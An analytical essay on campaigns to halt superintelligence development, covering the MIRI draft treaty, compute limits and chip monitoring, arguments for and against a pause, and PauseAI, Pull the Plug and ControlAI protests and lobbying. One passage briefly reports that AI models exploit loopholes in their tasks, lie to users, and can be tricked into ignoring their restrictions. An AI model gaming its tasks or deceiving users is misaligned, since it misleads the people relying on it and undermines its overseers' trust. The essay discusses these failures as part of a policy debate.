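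The MIRI treaty would restrict new training more tightly than PauseAI's proposal. Its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of PauseAI's, and slightly below what some leading open models needed in 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors, while smaller ones would not. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. Before lifting it, they would want years of success in alignment research (work on giving AI the goals people intend) and an internationally monitored project to continue development.

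Some related proposals are milder. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence only until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Stuart Russell denies that this is a ban "in the usual sense" and calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with strict oversight above a compute threshold, under which a network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if they found the risks unacceptable. Development would otherwise continue, whereas under the MIRI treaty it would stop until governments agreed to resume it.

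### How governments would enforce a halt

Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, according to Scher and colleagues, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need. Under the MIRI treaty, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Countries outside the treaty would normally receive neither AI chips nor the equipment to make them. China is developing its own supply chain, which is one reason the treaty would not work without China.

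Chips already in use are harder to control. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a monitored facility. Officials would look for unregistered clusters through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

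On the paper's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but 100 would take about four months and 1,000 only 12 days. Someone could therefore complete a prohibited run at a site that inspectors might never find. With 2025 methods, the resulting model would be somewhat weaker than the best open models of that year, so one violation need not be a disaster. It would be much more worrying if methods had improved by then.

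Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips were doing. Training a new model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it can be hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

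The treaty allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China, must approve each one by consensus. Either country could therefore block inspections on its own soil, where the other would most want them. The treaty partly makes up for this by sharing all monitoring data with both countries and leaving their intelligence services free to investigate.

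National law would set the penalties for people and companies. ControlAI's bill provides for up to life imprisonment and company fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would also have to order the destruction of the models and equipment involved. A US bill provides for up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

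The MIRI treaty's first measures against states are trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb data centres, even in a country that had never signed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Any member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. A country that withdrew would remain a legitimate target if it later tried to build superintelligence.

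### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less compute, so a fixed limit gets weaker every year. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the limit is C, then after t years a training run at the limit can match one that would have needed C × 3ᵗ FLOP with the original methods. To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the limit to C ÷ 3ᵗ and reduce the maximum size of unmonitored clusters at the same rate.

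| Years after the limit takes effect | Worth of a 10²⁴ FLOP run, with the original methods | Limit needed to hold capability constant | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

Within three years, a single H100 would be too powerful to leave unmonitored. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. PauseAI's limit has the same weakness. If GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, as Stop AI estimates, then at this rate a developer could match it at the end of 2026 with about a sixtieth of that compute. Systems much more capable than GPT-4 would fall under the compute limit, and PauseAI would have to depend on predictions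 of capability, which are much less reliable.

The threefold rate is uncertain, and progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit one invention, the transformer architecture behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, equal to almost two years' progress. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 has fallen from about $43,000 to $73. That is a fall of about 2.5 times a year over the seven years since GPT-2 came out in 2019. Some of the fall came from cheaper computing, so algorithms alone must have contributed less.

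This erosion is the main reason the MIRI treaty restricts research. The treaty would ban or closely monitor work that made general AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments would interview such people, keep track of where they worked and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the treaty and probably the hardest to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers can look for a better algorithm. PauseAI suggests a narrower long-term policy of restricting the publication of such algorithms.

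### "AI beyond human control may come soon"

The case for a pause starts with the speed of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, including the kind of work that goes into building AI. Campaigners particularly fear AI systems that can do AI research by themselves, because each generation could then speed up the next.

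Sceptics can fairly answer that completing software tasks is a long way from overpowering governments. Yann LeCun has compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", as quoted in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a forum post that favours a treaty with a pause held in reserve. If he is right, a halt now would give up years of benefits before there was any danger.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it. They also argue that delay makes a halt harder to enforce. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to police how people use it as well as how they train new ones, and by then there are more chips to find. An essay in Persuasion warns that within a few years the necessary resources could become too small to monitor.

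LeCun's comparison looks weak after the progress of the past two years. METR's results do not show when superintelligence will arrive, but they make an early date hard to rule out. For people who remain unsure, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests building an "Off Switch", the inspections and legal powers that a halt would need, before deciding whether to use it. MIRI's researchers would rather not wait. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published for the MIRI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they doubt the situation will become much clearer in time.

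### "Nobody has a reliable way to make it safe"

Developers have not yet solved problems much easier than controlling a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick models into ignoring their restrictions. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite efforts to train this out of them. If a far more capable system failed seriously even once, it might be impossible to recover.

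Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objected to the 2025 call for a ban by asking how anyone could prove that a superintelligence was safe without building one, Marketing AI Institute reported. A ban that lasted until somebody had proof would either be permanent or require an official body to build what the ban prohibited.

Stop AI agrees that proof is impossible and concludes that nobody should ever build AGI. Scher and colleagues accept that an official project might eventually go ahead, after years of success with weaker systems. Ball's point seems to me strongest against PauseAI, which asks for a guarantee, because no experiment on weaker systems could guarantee how a much stronger one would behave. It is weaker against a standard based on accumulated evidence, though governments would still have to agree on how much evidence was enough.

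### "Safety research is falling behind"

Campaigners hope that a pause in capabilities would give safety research time to catch up. The main alternative is to have AI do the safety research, and a pause would then deny researchers better tools just as they were becoming useful. This objection has grown stronger in 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

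Scher and colleagues had already given two reasons not to rely on this approach. Early systems may not solve the hardest problems, and systems that could solve them may be too dangerous to trust. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) provides some support for the first reason. When models chose the better of two safety research proposals, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. AI agents therefore seem most useful where researchers can easily measure success, and nobody can yet measure whether a superintelligence would stay under control. The MIRI treaty would in any case leave existing models running, so safety researchers would keep the tools they had at the start of the halt.

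### "Governments can enforce a halt"

A halt by one country would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Leahy and Alfour oppose even an American ban on new data centres, which they call "unilateral disarmament", and prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Stop AI plans to win in the United States first and then help people in China and Russia resist their governments, but it gives little reason to expect success there.

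China may have more to gain from a freeze than American critics assume. The research group Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but it suggests that the United States would give up the larger advantage. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their treaty's drawbacks. However, if Chinese companies can stay within months of the frontier with so much less compute, chip controls will restrain them less than one might hope.

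Each side would also suspect the other of running a secret project. Smuggled chips could supply one, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News. The treaty would make smuggling harder by tracking every new AI chip to its destination, which today's export controls do not do. Intelligence services would probably notice a secret project on the scale of current frontier training from its buildings and power use. The treaty relies mostly on informers and the fear of punishment to prevent small projects, and these would become less adequate as algorithms improved.

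Even a halt that everybody obeyed could end badly. If developers emerged with better methods and a stock of unused chips, their first new system might be several generations ahead of the last, and they would have had no chance to learn from the ones in between. This danger grows with the length of the halt. At the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, the same chips would be 27 times as effective after three years, but only about 1.7 times as effective after the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

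The MIRI treaty addresses this by restricting research and allowing the council to cap chip production. PauseAI suggests limits on algorithms and hardware for similar reasons, and concedes that a badly designed pause can backfire. The answer is good in principle, but it depends on the research restrictions, which would be the hardest part of the plan for governments to enforce.

### "Waiting costs less than racing"

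Barnett and Scher compare a coordinated halt with three other futures: an American government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. In their judgement, the risk of losing control of AI is low under a halt, high under the first two alternatives and medium under the third. They also judge the risk of war to be low under a halt, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that authorises air strikes.

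A pause could lead to a great many deaths if better AI would have cured diseases, and it would slow economic growth. Campaigners answer that specialised systems, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, would remain legal. This would prevent only part of the loss, because people increasingly use general models for scientific work too. Leahy and Alfour themselves mention the growing use of AI agents in mathematics, and say that more than half of software tasks involve AI.

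Whether a pause would save lives overall depends heavily on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction, and there is very little evidence about that. On a rough calculation, if a pause removed a 10% chance of AI killing all 8 billion people now alive, it would save 800 million lives on average, about as many as die in 13 years at the current rate of 60 million a year. Even if AI would otherwise have ended all deaths immediately, a pause of less than 13 years would therefore save more lives than the delay would lose. If AI would have prevented only one death in ten, the break-even point would be about 130 years. If the pause reduced the risk by only one percentage point, the two break-even points would fall to 16 months and 13 years. Counting future generations would favour a longer pause, while counting benefits other than saved lives would favour a shorter one.

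Finally, whoever enforced a halt would gain a lot of power. Under ControlAI's bill, the Home Secretary could order a company that had broken no rule to stop its work for six months, and could renew the order after giving Parliament reasons. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the current race is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. To limit abuse, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight.

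The comparison is fair if somebody would otherwise build a superintelligence that they could control. But the treaty's safeguards are weak against the two founding powers. The Executive Council reviews any use of force after it happens, and since it decides by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike without the attacker's agreement. Admitting more countries to the council would spread power, but each new member would gain a veto over inspections.

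## Marches and alliances with other critics of AI

Governments will not negotiate a treaty like this without a political reason, and pause groups try to give them one partly by marching. Their protests have grown from a handful of people in 2023 to around 1,000 in November 2026. These protests are still small, and some organisers have looked for allies among people who worry about AI for other reasons, such as jobs, copyright or the spread of data centres.

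### How the London march came together

In its guide for organisers, PauseAI recommends protesting somewhere that is easy to reach and fits the message, such as a company's headquarters, a parliament or a ministry, ideally on a date when something relevant is happening there. It then advises organisers to settle on a clear demand, write a press release and put up a web page.

The march of 28 February 2026 followed this advice closely. It took place in King's Cross, where OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google have offices, so people could protest outside all four in one afternoon. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm AI already does, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies.

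PauseAI wanted the head of every AI company to publicly support a pause "in principle", meaning that they would pause if every other developer did so at the same time and independent auditors checked. It did not ask the companies to stop work, and a chief executive could meet its request in one sentence. The condition that all developers pause together also answers the usual excuse that a company that stops alone hands the lead to its rivals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already told an interviewer that he would support such a pause, and PauseAI counted him as the first of three, with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic remaining. In the forum post *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), an attendee recalled his words as "I think so" and wished they had been firmer.

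Granting such an easy demand changes little. Hassabis's answer allowed his company to carry on training new models, and it did. Campaigners do gain a quotation to show governments, which is useful if the main obstacle to a treaty is the belief that the industry would never accept one.

Marching in Britain does not require a permit, but organisers have to notify the police. They can commit a crime by failing to do so or by giving the wrong details, according to Liberty's *How to organise a protest*. A stationary demonstration requires no notice, so it is a better choice when news breaks. In September 2026, PauseAI UK gathered outside Downing Street a week after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), the warning prompted the protest. For the February march, PauseAI liaised with the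 police and promised a legal, family-friendly event. Organisers in San Francisco gave a similar assurance the following month. *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal to hesitant readers, said police would escort the marchers the entire way.

Most volunteers have never arranged anything like this, so PauseAI trains them. Its PauseCon conferences consist mainly of workshops that should prepare people to run local groups and events at home (Jonathan@PauseAI, 2026, *PauseCon London '26*). The three-day London conference in 2026 drew 107 people, according to PauseAI's events page *PauseCon London 2026*, compared with about 60 at the first PauseCon a year earlier. Conferences also help bring people to protests. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK finds it much easier to get people to sign up for a talk than for a march, so he likes to hold the two close together and invite the talk's audience to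 the march.

At the march, organisers handed out orange and black placards, a host led chants, and speakers addressed the crowd at each stop. PauseAI published a press release the same day with a turnout figure, photographs and a quotation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom it had met that week. Several national and international outlets covered the march. One full-time volunteer thought they would have covered it more if it had not coincided with a war in Iran and a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

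### Counting the marchers

Estimates of the February turnout range from 100 to "thousands", partly because people counted at different times. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) reports about 100 activists at the opening rally. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives about 300 at the peak and cites Pull the Plug's estimate of 500 over the whole day, including an assembly after the march. PauseAI (2026) reported "more than 300". *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, written by an attendee, also gives a guess of 300, with 80% confidence that the true figure was between 200 and 500. Only Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account, reports thousands.

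The best estimate is therefore that about 300 people marched at once, and 500 is plausible for everyone who came at some point. Miller considers even the 300 very uncertain, because the organisers never had the whole crowd in view. Estimates can differ much more for larger marches. After a London demonstration against the far right in March 2026, organisers claimed half a million people had attended, while the police estimated about 50,000, according to The Independent's *Tens of thousands march in London in ‘biggest’ protest against far right* (2026).

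Attendance at the November rally is much less well documented. Only Mills gives a number, around 1,000. Mills's article repeats PauseAI's description of the rally as its largest yet, so the count may well be PauseAI's own. The "hundreds" in the article's headline refers to a different march, which Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion held on 5 December.

| Date | Protest | Attendance | Source of the count |
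|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 | Joseph Miller, who was one of them |
| May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | 5 | Politico |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | "A few dozen"; about 60 | Transformer; a contemporary estimate |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug |
| March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Tech Newsday |
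| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally | Around 1,000 | Mills, possibly from PauseAI |
| 5 December 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | "Hundreds" | Mills |

Campaigners have often billed a protest as the largest AI safety protest ever. In October 2023, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* advertised events in seven places across six countries, and campaigners made the same claim again in February 2026. The claims were probably true, but earlier turnouts were so low that the record was easy to break.

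Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) describes the San Francisco march, where protesters made much the same conditional demand as in London. The organisers, Stop the AI Race, also attracted academics and former employees of AI companies. This suggests that the London turnout was not due only to one unusually capable chapter, though London has had the largest crowds since 2023.

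### Does attendance double every seven months?

In the first half of 2026, PauseAI UK told potential donors that its protests were doubling in size roughly every seven months. The February and November protests were 8.7 months apart, so growth in attendance from 300 to 1,000 means a doubling time of five months (8.7 ÷ log₂(1,000/300)).

That result depends heavily on which counts one compares. If the November figure covers everyone who attended during the day, the right starting point is 500, and the doubling time rises to almost nine months. On the other hand, PauseAI shared the February march with other groups and apparently held the November rally alone. Miller said that PauseAI and Pull the Plug had brought about equal numbers in February, which would mean around 150 people each. He thought 150 was too low for PauseAI, because many people had come for both groups. A commenter who had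 looked at the online sign-ups guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, but Miller said that PauseAI had more sign-ups.

| February count | November count | Doubling time | When a march would reach one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (PauseAI's share) | 1,000 | 3.2 months | Mid-2029 |
| 300 (peak) | 1,000 | 5 months | Early 2031 |
| 300 (peak) | 713 (the forecast) | 7 months, as PauseAI UK claimed | Late 2032 |
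| 500 (whole day) | 1,000 | 8.7 months | Early 2034 |
| 300 (peak) | 500, if the report doubled the true figure | 12 months | 2037 |

PauseAI UK's claim is well within this range, and the November rally beat its forecast if Mills's figure is right. But two data points are not enough to show that growth is exponential. The same numbers could come from a sudden jump in September, when news of hacking by AI agents and the warnings from Anthropic brought a rush of sign-ups. Miller described this pattern to Foot, with steady growth followed by a week in which "it has all completely changed".

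Miller has also observed that attendance closely follows the work spent on organising, and he attributed a poor turnout in February 2025 to having been busy with other things. Some of the growth may therefore reflect the chapter's gaining a deputy director and experienced volunteers, rather than growing public concern. Miller has said that nobody should treat the seven months as a precise figure.

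The rate matters because PauseAI UK has described a march of a million people in Westminster as one way to win a pause. If attendance doubles every seven months, a march in early 2029 would have about 10,000 people. The chapter's scenario therefore relies on a serious but survivable AI disaster to draw the rest. One reader of its appeal multiplied a 50% chance that growth continues by a 10% chance of such a disaster and a 10% chance that the government then responds, and got 0.5%. Miller objected that a government would be fairly likely to respond after a disaster, and put the chance of a disaster nearer 30%. If "fairly likely" means 50%, the result is 7.5%. Nobody has good evidence for any of these inputs, but the calculation shows that the plan depends far more on a disaster than on whether attendance doubles in five months or nine.

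### Why polls and crowds differ so much

Restrictions on advanced AI appear to be popular in polls. In a 2023 YouGov survey for ControlAI, 60% of Britons supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). In an American survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% wanted developers never to build superhuman AI, or to wait until it was proved safe and controllable. Advocates of a ban commissioned both surveys, and the British one is now old, but the wording alone is unlikely to explain majorities of this size.

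Sixty per cent of British adults is more than 30 million people. If all of the roughly 1,000 people at the November rally came from that group, about one in 30,000 of its members attended. That gap is very large for a policy that its supporters consider a matter of survival, even though every cause has far more sympathisers than marchers and agreeing with a pollster takes only a few seconds.

One reason seems to be that the threat of extinction does not motivate people to act. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised, pre-registered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The trial measured what people said they would do, not whether they would actually march. But there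 is no obvious reason why this would put extinction last, and random assignment makes the trial much better evidence than organisers' impressions.

People may also believe the warning but assume that others will deal with it. Benjamin Schmidt, a PauseAI activist in Germany who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics, used to think this way. He told the Walsroder Zeitung (*PauseAI*, 2026) that he had thought superintelligence was at least 50 years off, had doubted that anyone would be foolish enough to build a machine they could not control, and had assumed that other people would take care of it if someone did. In September 2026, days after the heads of large AI companies had warned about superintelligence, PauseAI held a rally in Berlin that was still one of the first of its kind in Germany. Other sympathisers say the danger feels so large that nothing they do could affect it.

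Even most people who work on AI safety do not join marches. The essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* complains that little more than 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington linked to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, fewer than work in the field. People in the field are well informed, but some probably doubt that marching works, dislike protests or fear for their reputations.

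Miller's own explanation is more hopeful. He thinks each person needs a certain amount of evidence before becoming concerned, with these thresholds spread along a bell curve, and he expects AI progress to push more and more people past theirs. PauseAI UK therefore spends little effort on persuading the public and concentrates on giving worried people something to do. The September surge fits this account reasonably well. But if 60% of Britons already supported a ban in 2023, most of them were concerned long before the surge and did not march, so the shortage of marchers must come mainly from the difficulty of moving people from concern to action.

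### What the allies want

Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped start Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. They want citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who hear evidence and reach a decision, to have legally binding power over how companies develop AI. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its call for the December march, the group objects to the use of copyrighted work for training, mass misinformation, surveillance and the environmental damage done by data centres. It argues that these harms fall hardest on groups such as women, trans people and ethnic minorities. Lurken told Transformer that both sides had good points in the old argument between people who worry about present harms and those who worry about extinction, and that nobody had to choose.

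The American group Irreplaceable started in August 2026. Its founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade union officials, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). On 20 October it led a walkout across 50 cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development, so that the public and Congress could set rules. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs about water and data centres. Nobody has published a full national count, but if every site had drawn as many people, the total would have been about 1,200.

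Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, Women's March and Food & Water Watch. Three come from the campaign against catastrophic AI risk: Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is on the list. Irreplaceable still gives extinction a prominent place. Its appeal begins with warnings from employees and heads of AI companies, then turns to lost jobs, stolen work, surveillance and the climate.

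Irreplaceable is modelled on the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which brought a million people to Central Park in New York in June 1982. It claims that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The two governments never agreed to the freeze, and they did not sign a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles until 1987. Historians can reasonably argue that the protests helped, but the precedent suggests that even after a march that large, a change in policy may take years and may differ from what the marchers asked for.

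In London, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led a march on 5 December from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. They wanted the government to control the expansion of AI and data centres. *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a Telugu news report (Kumar, 2026), lists fears about jobs and inequality among the marchers' reasons. People who signed up in advance could choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, or "Other", but there was no bloc for those worried about human extinction from AI.

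These concerns lead to different policies, several of which could succeed without slowing frontier AI much. Below are examples of remedies that might satisfy each group.

| Concern | Who raises it | A remedy that might satisfy them | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Unions, Irreplaceable | Limits on layoffs, or support for displaced workers | Little |
| Climate, water and land | Extinction Rebellion, Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch | Limits on new data centres | Slower growth, unless companies build elsewhere |
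| Copyright | Artists, Pull the Plug | Consent and payment for training data | Higher costs |
| Democratic control | Pull the Plug, Assemble | Binding citizens' assemblies | Depends on what the assemblies decide |
| Extinction | PauseAI, Stop the AI Race | An international pause | Stops it |

In March 2026, a coalition from the American left and right launched the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which tries to combine these concerns in one document. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence on much the same terms as the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, as well as legal accountability for AI companies and measures against concentrated power. An organisation can sign because of one clause and care little about the rest, so the list of signatories is weaker evidence of support for a prohibition than it appears.

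### Do broad coalitions bury the extinction message?

The argument for alliances starts from the weakness of the civil society response to AI. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), a report for Social Change Lab, describes that response as small, concentrated in rich countries and divided over whether to focus on present harms or extinction. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, considers the climate movement a better model. Some climate groups made the idea of an emergency familiar, while others fought for particular local changes. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, she recommends the same diversity of strategy and tactics for AI. Climate campaigners also had some success in linking a distant danger to something people could already feel, such as traffic pollution.

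A coalition may also reach people whom PauseAI cannot. Those who came to King's Cross in February included people worried about water use and picture-book illustrators who feared that AI would replace them. Few of the people Transformer's reporter asked had followed the week's biggest AI story, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. One PauseAI volunteer argued afterwards that attendance had gone up with little harm to the message, and that the fear of losing power to machines leads naturally to the fear of extinction.

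*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* records the opposite impression, from an attendee who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise enthusiastic about AI. He liked the speech by PauseAI's Maxime Fournes, but found that most of the other speeches were about monopolies, big technology companies or nuclear-powered data centres. He did not join in when the crowd told "techbros" to get back in the basement. At his table in the assembly, three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things, yet in the final summary extinction became the first item on a long list. Another table had agreed that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. He might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held jointly with a group he disliked.

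Another attendee had the reverse complaint. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* objects that speakers hyped AI with "doomer" talk about how powerful it would become, and calls this the worst possible basis for a popular front. Two blog posts prove little about 300 people, but they do show that a mixed platform can put off supporters on both sides. A head count at the march would not show how many people decided not to come again.

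A PauseAI organiser spent about a year hoping that people who joined for other reasons would come to care about the risk of extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often end up caring about animals. He persuaded the administrators of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with some 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. He now believes that every action should put extinction first, even when the occasion is narrower, as when PauseAI protested in June 2025 that DeepMind had broken its safety commitments.

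This seems to conflict with the Social Change Lab trial, in which extinction was the least motivating subject. Both findings can be true if people who are angry about copyright will act on copyright but see no reason to do so through PauseAI. Campaigning on near-term harms would then draw people to marches against those harms but recruit few of them to the campaign for a pause.

Turnout in 2026 gives modest support to this reading. PauseAI's November rally, apparently staged without partners, drew around 1,000 people, while the Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion march two weeks later drew hundreds. In San Francisco, nearly 200 people marched against the AI race in March, and about two dozen joined Irreplaceable's much broader walkout in October. These events are hard to compare, because the walkout fell on a Tuesday and had dozens of other sites, and PauseAI's rally followed a season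 of alarming news about the danger it campaigns on. Still, there is little evidence so far that a wider range of grievances produces bigger crowds.

Miller tries to ally PauseAI UK with other critics of AI without weakening its own demand. The group presents job losses, autonomous weapons and extinction as points on a single spectrum that people move along as AI becomes more powerful. It leaves campaigns against today's products to others, and relies on its name to stop allies or journalists from softening its demand. It therefore has a reason to march with other groups only occasionally, when the event leaves room for that demand.

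What the partners agree on probably matters more than how many of them there are. In February they marched together, but the demand on chief executives was PauseAI's, and many speakers never mentioned it. Irreplaceable's partners had very different reasons for walking out, but they all endorsed a freeze, so even a speech about water supported the policy that pause campaigners want. The partners may later disagree about when the freeze should end. If it is meant to give Congress time to write rules, a union or a climate group could reasonably want to end it once Congress has passed good laws on jobs and data centres. PauseAI would want it to continue until somebody knew how to control a superintelligence, and by then most of its allies might have stopped campaigning.

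## Lobbying legislators

One person can brief a legislator, without the hundreds of people a march needs to get noticed. ControlAI built its British campaign on this. About three of its staff lobby Parliament, where they had no contacts when they started in late 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed ControlAI's statement on superintelligence. PauseAI and PauseAI US also lobby, mainly through volunteers who write to their own representatives and ask to meet them. This lobbying has led to debates, bills and sympathetic speeches, though it is often hard to tell how much would have happened anyway.

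### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI's staff email legislators they have never met to ask for a meeting. At the meeting, they explain why superintelligence could cause human extinction and what governments could do about it, and ask the legislator to sign the statement. They then ask the legislator to speak publicly about the risk and to act in Parliament, for instance by calling a debate or proposing an amendment. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, by the group's founder, Andrea (2026), reports that legislators who had never heard of the danger often leave the meeting as supporters.

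Slightly under half of the legislators ControlAI meets have agreed to support its campaign. In 2025, Ben and Severin reported that it had persuaded 31 of the 70 legislators it had met (44%). A year later, the rate was about 48.5% among those who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, according to a forum post that lgonza co-wrote. All of these legislators had accepted an invitation to talk about AI and extinction, so they were probably easier to persuade than their colleagues.

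Meetings do not account for every signature. If each of the 160 or so meetings had been with one undecided legislator, a rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatures. Most of the other 47 presumably came from people who signed by email or before their meeting started, whom lgonza leaves out of the rate. Emails from the public added few signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, which led to perhaps five to ten signatures.

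Some of the supporters ControlAI lists already knew the subject well, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chaired a House of Lords inquiry into AI in 2017 and 2018. Both would surely have taken an interest in AI regulation without a briefing, but perhaps not in the risk of extinction.

### What a signature commits a legislator to

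The statement's signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They praise specialised AI but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

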